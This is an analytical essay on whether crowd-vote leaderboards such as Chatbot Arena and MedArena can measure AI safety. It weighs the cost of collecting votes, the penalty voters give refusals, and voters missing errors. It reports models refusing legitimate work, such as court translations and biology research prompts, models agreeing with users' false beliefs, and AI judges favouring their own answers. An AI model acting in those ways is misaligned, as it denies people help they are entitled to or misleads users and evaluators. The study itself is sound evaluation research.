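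Evaluators can also reuse rare prompts. They could take 50 real overdose questions, have each finalist answer them and show the answers to new voters. But votes on the same question tend to agree. If the correlation between two such votes is 0.2, 1,000 votes spread over 50 questions provide only as much information as about 208 independent votes. Spread over 100 questions, they would provide as much as about 357, so finding more questions helps more than finding more voters for the old ones.

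Paying ordinary people to vote is fairly cheap. HUMAINE's participants earned £9 an hour, so 1,000 votes would cost £1,500 in wages if each comparison took ten minutes. Scale AI's voters are unpaid volunteers who instead get free access to models that "typically cost hundreds of dollars a month", according to a product manager quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025).

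Arena's terms prohibit paying or accepting compensation for votes, to protect the leaderboard from manipulation, so targeted collection with paid voters needs either a separate site or Arena's cooperation. A precedent for such cooperation is BiomedArena, an evaluation track for biomedical research that Arena announced with the company DataTecnica. Many harmful requests violate the terms themselves, so collecting them would need a separate arrangement even if nobody were paid. The prompts that hired testers invent may also differ from those of real attackers.

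Recruiting experts is the most expensive option if they charge for their time. At an assumed £90 an hour, 1,000 ten-minute comparisons would cost £15,000, ten times as much as with HUMAINE's participants. Arena's expert ranking can't serve as a free substitute because nobody checks who writes its prompts.

Experts write different prompts as well as judging answers differently. Scale Labs, the research site of Scale AI, reports that 61.2% of medical professionals' prompts in their own field were highly difficult, as were 50.7% of legal professionals'. A panel of doctors could therefore supply many of the prompts missing from a public arena, but a hospital would still need patients to write the questions that patients ask.

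Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *MedArena* with a site that only clinicians may use. US users sign in through Doximity, a professional network that most American doctors belong to, or enter the number that identifies them as a licensed provider. Users elsewhere give credentials that nobody verifies. Each clinician asks a question, compares answers from two of 12 models and votes. They can then have two other models answer the same question, so a rare prompt can produce several comparisons.

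Rarity is much less of a problem on the site, where about a third of the prompts concern treatment and guidelines, a category that includes drug doses. If a hospital wanted such prompts to make up half of its target mix, each vote on them would need a weight of only about 1.5.

MedArena has too few votes for a precise ranking. Between March and November 2025, 357 clinicians cast 1,571 votes, or about 260 battles per model, which implies a margin of roughly ±42 points. Counting only the treatment prompts would leave each model with fewer than 90 battles and a margin of about ±73 points. The top of the ranking was accordingly unstable. When Wu and colleagues corrected for answer style, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking fell from first place to third and Gemini 2.5 Pro moved up to first. At the same pace, the site would need about two and a half years to give each of its 12 models 1,000 battles, and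 by then most of those models would be obsolete.

Clinicians on MedArena can't supply every missing prompt either. The site asks them to leave out protected health information, because the models' public interfaces don't comply with HIPAA, the US law on medical privacy. To get votes on questions with full patient charts, a hospital would probably have to run the comparison on its own systems with its own staff.

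## Does a user's vote on a sensitive prompt measure safety?

An importance weight changes how much a vote counts, but not what the voter was judging. Votes on harmful requests can mislead because the voter may want the harmful answer. Even with a weight of 50, a vote on a phishing request only records which answer was preferred by someone who wanted a phishing message. The bank customers who would receive the message don't vote. On high-stakes prompts, votes can also mislead when the voter doesn't know enough to judge the answers. For example, a parent who asks about paracetamol wants the right dose, but may not be able to tell which of two confident answers gives it.

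### How often refusals win

In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) measured how Chatbot Arena users vote when a model declines a request. From 57,477 votes, Pasch kept the 49,938 on single-prompt battles and excluded longer conversations, where users may rephrase a request to get around a refusal.

Pasch labelled 3,500 answers by hand and used them to train a classifier, which labelled the rest. An ethical refusal declines a request for reasons of safety, law or propriety. A technical refusal cites the model's limits, such as having no access to today's gold price. An answer counts as a disclaimer if it mentions one of these concerns but still attempts the task. The last column below counts each tie as half a win.

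| Type of answer | Number | Win | Loss | Tie | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 87,054 | 36% | 33% | 31% | 51.5% |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1,235 | 38% | 34% | 28% | 52% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5,730 | 30% | 39% | 31% | 45.5% |
| Technical refusal | 3,202 | 16% | 46% | 39% | 35.5% |
| Ethical refusal | 2,655 | 8% | 51% | 41% | 28.5% |

Ethical refusals won only 4% of the time against normal answers. Pasch found that an ethical refusal lowered the chance of a win by 37 percentage points, compared with 21 for a technical refusal, even after controlling for the model, its opponent and the length of the answers. This suggests that weak models refusing more often doesn't fully explain the penalty.

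The classifier labelled 88% of test answers correctly, but Pasch had picked them from battles containing phrases such as "I'm sorry", where refusals are common. Refusals are rare in the full data. If the classifier mislabelled even 0.5% of normal answers as ethical refusals, those mistakes would make up about a sixth of the category and raise its win rate, so the true penalty for ethical refusals may be larger than the measured one.

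Voters were somewhat more accepting of ethical refusals when OpenAI's moderation filter had flagged the prompt, as it had for 30% of the prompts that drew such a refusal. Refusals won 11% of battles on flagged prompts and lost 43%, compared with 7% and 55% on the others. They did better still on prompts flagged for illicit activity, winning 15% and losing 34%, but voters preferred the other answer more than twice as often. On sexual and violent prompts they won 5%. Pasch reports identical percentages for those two groups, although one had 42 prompts and the other 234, so one row may be a copying error.

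Among ethical refusals, an answer one standard deviation longer won 9 percentage points more often, and one closer in meaning to the prompt won 1.6 points more often. A developer might therefore improve a model's score by making its refusals longer, without changing what it refuses.

### What the penalty does to a reweighted ranking

Suppose model A refuses 40% of harmful requests and model B never refuses. With Pasch's averages, A's score on these prompts is

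0.4 × 28.5 + 0.6 × 51.5 = 42.3

or about 42%, against 51.5% for B. If the two models do equally well on everything else and harmful requests make up 3% of the mix, A's overall score is only 0.3 percentage points lower, or about 2 points on Arena's scale. Raising harmful requests to half of the mix widens the deficit to 4.6 percentage points, or about 32 Arena points. That is almost the whole distance between first and fifteenth place in November 2026. A would drop this far even if every one of its refusals was right.

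The true effect could be larger, because the 51.5% comes from all prompts. On harmful requests, a model that complies will often face an opponent that refuses. If all the other models refused 40% of the time, compliant answers would have to score about 64% for the average score to be 50%. B's lead over A on these prompts would then be 14 percentage points instead of 9.

Pasch's data are old and include models such as Vicuna-13B and early versions of GPT-4. Newer models may refuse less often or more tactfully, and no newer study appears to have repeated the count. The limited evidence since then is consistent with Pasch's findings. In July 2026, Arena wrote that uninformative refusals "perform poorly in terms of human preference", though it gave no figure. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) examined 3,200 responses and found that most models justify refusals with ethical reasons that shift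 the blame onto the user. Pasch suspects that such moralising is why voters punish ethical refusals more than technical ones.

In *User preferences for large language model refusals*, Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) studied competition between AI companies, also using Arena data. They found that proprietary models give better answers but refuse more, which lets weaker open-source models compete for risky prompts. Giving those prompts extra weight would therefore favour the weaker models. Their statistical model also allows refusals to affect whether people send risky prompts. If refusals do discourage people from sending them, the mix of prompts collected depends partly on the policies of the models being ranked.

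*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that separates the effect of the user's motive from that of the model's answer. Each of 480 participants rated eight answers, reading a request and a motive for it before each one. For example, someone asking for classic jokes might be compiling a light-hearted book, or looking for material to offend a particular group. The answers ranged from a flat refusal to full compliance.

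Participants rated full compliance highest, whatever the motive behind the request. They preferred what Zheng and colleagues call partial compliance to other ways of withholding help. In partial compliance, the model gives general information but no usable details, without stating that it is declining. This lowered ratings less than half as much as a flat refusal did. Participants whose malicious request the model correctly refused reacted worse than those whose harmless request it wrongly refused.

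The participants were only role-playing, and the requests were mild. But the result also casts doubt on the simple fix of asking voters whether an answer was ethically appropriate. Participants' ratings of appropriateness depended mostly on whether the answer matched their expectations, and hardly at all on the motive behind the request. It would also be unwise to reward partial compliance on all safety-relevant prompts. A vague answer may be sensible when someone wants jokes to hurt people with, but it could leave a parent unsure about a dose.

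### When the refusal was needless

Voters are often right to vote against a refusal. The filter did not flag 70% of the prompts that drew ethical refusals in Pasch's data, including light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) tested models on court work, where descriptions of crimes are unavoidable. The models refused 6.4% of translations and 7.2% of summaries. A court has good reason to prefer a model that will translate its witness statements.

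*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) found much larger differences in biology. When 19 leading models were given the same research prompts in May 2026, their refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. At least some of these models must be making many mistakes, and biologists' votes would show which ones refuse too much.

Votes don't expose models that refuse too little, though. Suppose half of a set of sensitive prompts are harmful requests and half are harmless ones that look similar. A permissive model answers everything, a careful model refuses 90% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones, and an overcautious model refuses 90% of both. In the table, a justified refusal scores 33.5%, Pasch's result for flagged prompts, and a needless refusal scores 26%, Pasch's result for unflagged prompts. Any answer that complies scores 51.5%.

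| Model | Right decisions | Score from votes |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 50% | 51.5% |
| Careful | 90% | 42.1% |
| Overcautious | 50% | 31.9% |

The votes correctly rank the careful model above the overcautious one but put the permissive model first. The careful model would win only if voters preferred justified refusals to compliance, and Pasch found no category of prompt where they did.

### Whether voters notice mistakes

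On high-stakes prompts, voters and evaluators usually both want a correct answer, but voters can only reward accuracy they can recognize.

Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, estimated how much accuracy, style and the choice of model each affected Arena votes. They used 128,317 English-language battles from the summer of 2024 and from April to July 2025. A language model, GLM 5.2, scored each answer's accuracy from 0 to 10. The table compares pairs of answers that differ only in the feature named.

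| Answer | Compared with | Chance of winning, typical voter |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of 7 | Accuracy of 3 | 73% |
| Accuracy of 10 | Accuracy of 7 | 57% |
| One standard deviation longer | Average length | 60% |
| With a table | Without a table | 54% |

Accuracy had the largest effect overall, and voters almost never chose an answer that scored 0 for accuracy. But they were much better at rejecting bad answers than at telling a good one from a perfect one. A drop in accuracy from 10 to 7 lowers the log-odds of an answer being chosen by 0.29, while an extra standard deviation of length raises them by 0.39. A typical voter would therefore choose an answer with an accuracy of 7 over a perfect one slightly more than half the time if it were one standard deviation longer. The estimates imply that 16% of users give accuracy no weight.

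Some of that apparent indifference may come from the AI judge's own mistakes. When Claude Opus 4.8 rescored a sample, it agreed with the first judge on whether an answer's accuracy was low, middling or high in an estimated 81% of cases. The estimates also average over all English prompts, so they may not hold for sensitive ones. A parent may read an answer about a child's medicine dose more carefully than one about film titles, but may also find it harder to check.

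Nor does the accuracy score measure danger. An excellent answer with a decimal point in the wrong place might lose only a few marks.

Arena's own fact-checking supports the general finding. In July 2026 it published an analysis of more than 2 million claims from its text and search battles. In text battles, 87% of claims were true. Models that users preferred were only slightly more factual, and Arena concluded that user preference and factual accuracy are largely independent. It noted that a long answer full of facts can win votes while introducing errors. Medical answers were reasonably factual, but legal and government answers were the least factual of any field.

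Flattery could cause a similar problem, but the evidence is thinner. Petrova and colleagues cite earlier research in which people were less sensitive to errors and favoured answers that agreed with their own position. They also cite a study in which an assertive tone biased people's ratings. But Fradkin and colleagues found that a positive tone barely affected Arena votes. Answers with a positive tone won about 51% of the time against otherwise identical answers.

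Agreeing with a user's false belief is a more important kind of flattery here than cheerfulness. Someone who believes antibiotics cure colds may vote for an answer that agrees, even if its tone is neutral. To measure this, researchers would need prompts that contain a false belief, and pairs of answers that differ only in whether they correct it.

### Asking about safety, and asking experts

In HUMAINE, 65% of the answers to the question about trust, ethics and safety were ties, compared with 10% for the overall question. Petrova and colleagues suggest that the models may have become about equally safe, or that safety may be hard to judge in a conversation on a topic the participant chose. The second explanation seems more likely to account for most of the ties, since a chat about cooking, for example, gives a model few chances to do anything unsafe.

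Ties make a ranking less precise. On the safety question, 35 of every 100 answers favoured one model, compared with 90 on the overall question. If the better model won the same share of the non-tied votes on both questions, an evaluator would need about 2.6 times as many votes on safety to detect the difference between the models.

The votes that weren't ties seem to contain some separate information. Magistral Medium ranked second for smoothness of interaction but twelfth for trust, ethics and safety. But Gemini 2.5 Pro came first on every question, which might reflect all-round quality or just users liking it overall.

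Petrova and colleagues recommend targeted comparisons, in which models handle sensitive topics or give advice in high-stakes fields. These comparisons should reduce ties, but they wouldn't make lay people better at spotting a wrong dose. The experiment by Zheng and colleagues also suggests that people would still mark down justified refusals.

Experts should notice more errors than lay voters. But there are no lay votes on the answers that clinicians judged on MedArena, so nobody can tell how often the two groups would disagree. Presentation also influences clinicians, since a different model ranked first on MedArena after the correction for style.

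An expert's vote is also still a comparison, so it doesn't show whether either answer is safe. If both answers recommend a dangerous dose, one of them can still win, and an excellent answer can lose to another excellent one. Experts can avoid this problem by judging each answer on its own, as OpenAI's clinicians did.

### Keeping the target mix and replacing the votes

An evaluator can keep the target shares and change what goes into the average. The overall score becomes

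score = Σ q(c) × m(c)

where q(c) is a category's target share and m(c) is whatever measure suits that category. For everyday prompts it could still be the win rate. For high-stakes prompts it could be the share of answers that experts accept, and for harmful requests the share of correct decisions on a safety test.

Arena already mixes votes with another measure in an optional version of its text and search rankings. It extracts checkable claims from both answers, has search agents estimate the probability that each is true, and compares the averages. The answer with the higher average wins a "factuality battle". Arena then chooses the strengths that minimise

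(1 − w) × error in predicting votes + w × error in predicting factuality battles

apart from a small technical term, with w set to 25% by default. Suppose each error is an average over its own battles. With two models, the leader on votes then stays ahead unless its deficit on factuality is more than three times its lead on votes. A model that wins 51% of votes would need to win at least 47% of the factuality battles. Near the top, where votes are so evenly split, even this modest weight can reorder the list. According to Arena, OpenAI's and SpaceXAI's models rise or hold steady as the weight increases, while Anthropic's and Google's fall or hold steady.

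Scoring answers by the share of their claims that are true corrects for errors that voters miss, but not for how dangerous those errors are. If an answer makes ten claims and gets only a drug's dose wrong, it scores 90%. A shorter answer with five claims, whose only mistake is the year the drug went on sale, scores 80% and loses. The method suits harmful requests even less. Accurate instructions for making a weapon would count as factual, and a refusal would only tie with them.

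Expert grading avoids the first problem because a doctor can reject an answer for one dangerous sentence. Combining the grades with votes is harder. In a made-up example, a hospital's target mix has three parts.

| Category | Target share | Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | 50% | Win rate against the other model | 56% | 44% |
| High-stakes | 30% | Answers experts accept | 94% | 97% |
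| Harmful requests and harmless lookalikes | 20% | Right decisions | 60% | 90% |
| Overall | 100% | Weighted average | 68.2% | 69.1% |

B scores higher overall, but only because of the third category. On high-stakes prompts, A gives unacceptable answers twice as often as B, which lowers its overall score relative to B's by 0.9 percentage points, while its advantage on everyday prompts raises it by 6. A 12-point difference in popularity affects the score far more than a doubling of dangerous answers because the measures are on different scales. Correcting for this would require severity weights, which involve a value judgement.

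Grading also takes a lot of expert time. A panel would have to grade about 750 answers from each of two models to have an 80% chance of detecting that one gives unacceptable answers 3% of the time and the other 6%. At ten minutes an answer and £90 an hour, the grading would cost about £22,500.

A safety test can score models on harmful requests without voters, provided it doesn't simply count refusals. Counting refusals would make the model that refused 94.6% of the biology prompts in *RefusalBench* look like the safest of the 19. *RefusalBench* warns that refusal rates put models in the wrong order, and reports that Grok 4.20 was best at distinguishing tiers of risk. The benchmark also includes 15 prompts that every model should refuse, and three models failed even those. Fifteen prompts are enough to reveal a glaring fault, but a model that refused all of them could still comply with as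 many as 18% of similar requests.

Using an AI model in place of the voters would be cheaper than either and would reduce the penalty for refusing. When GPT-4o judged answers from Chatbot Arena, ethical refusals won 31% of their battles, compared with 8% under users' votes. They won 27% when Llama 3 70B was the judge. With GPT-4o's verdicts, the model that refuses 40% of harmful requests would trail by 2 percentage points instead of 4.6 in the half-harmful mix.

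That doesn't make GPT-4o's verdicts more correct, since a judge that rates refusals highly may also rate needless ones highly. Reward models, which score answers automatically during training, give conflicting rankings. Zheng and colleagues found that some ranked full compliance with apparently harmful requests first whatever the motive, while others ranked it lower. Arena reported in September 2026 that AI judges choose their own answers 70% more often than human voters choose those same answers.

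An evaluator can use safety scores as a minimum standard, which avoids adding up unlike measures. The hospital might exclude any model with more than 5% unacceptable answers on high-stakes prompts, or fewer than 85% correct decisions on harmful requests, and rank the rest by votes on everyday prompts. B would qualify and A wouldn't, even if users preferred A's cover letters. The hospital still has to choose the limits, and a model near a limit may pass or fail by chance. With 750 graded answers, a measured failure rate of 6% has a margin of error of ±1.7 percentage points, so A's true rate could be below the 5% limit.
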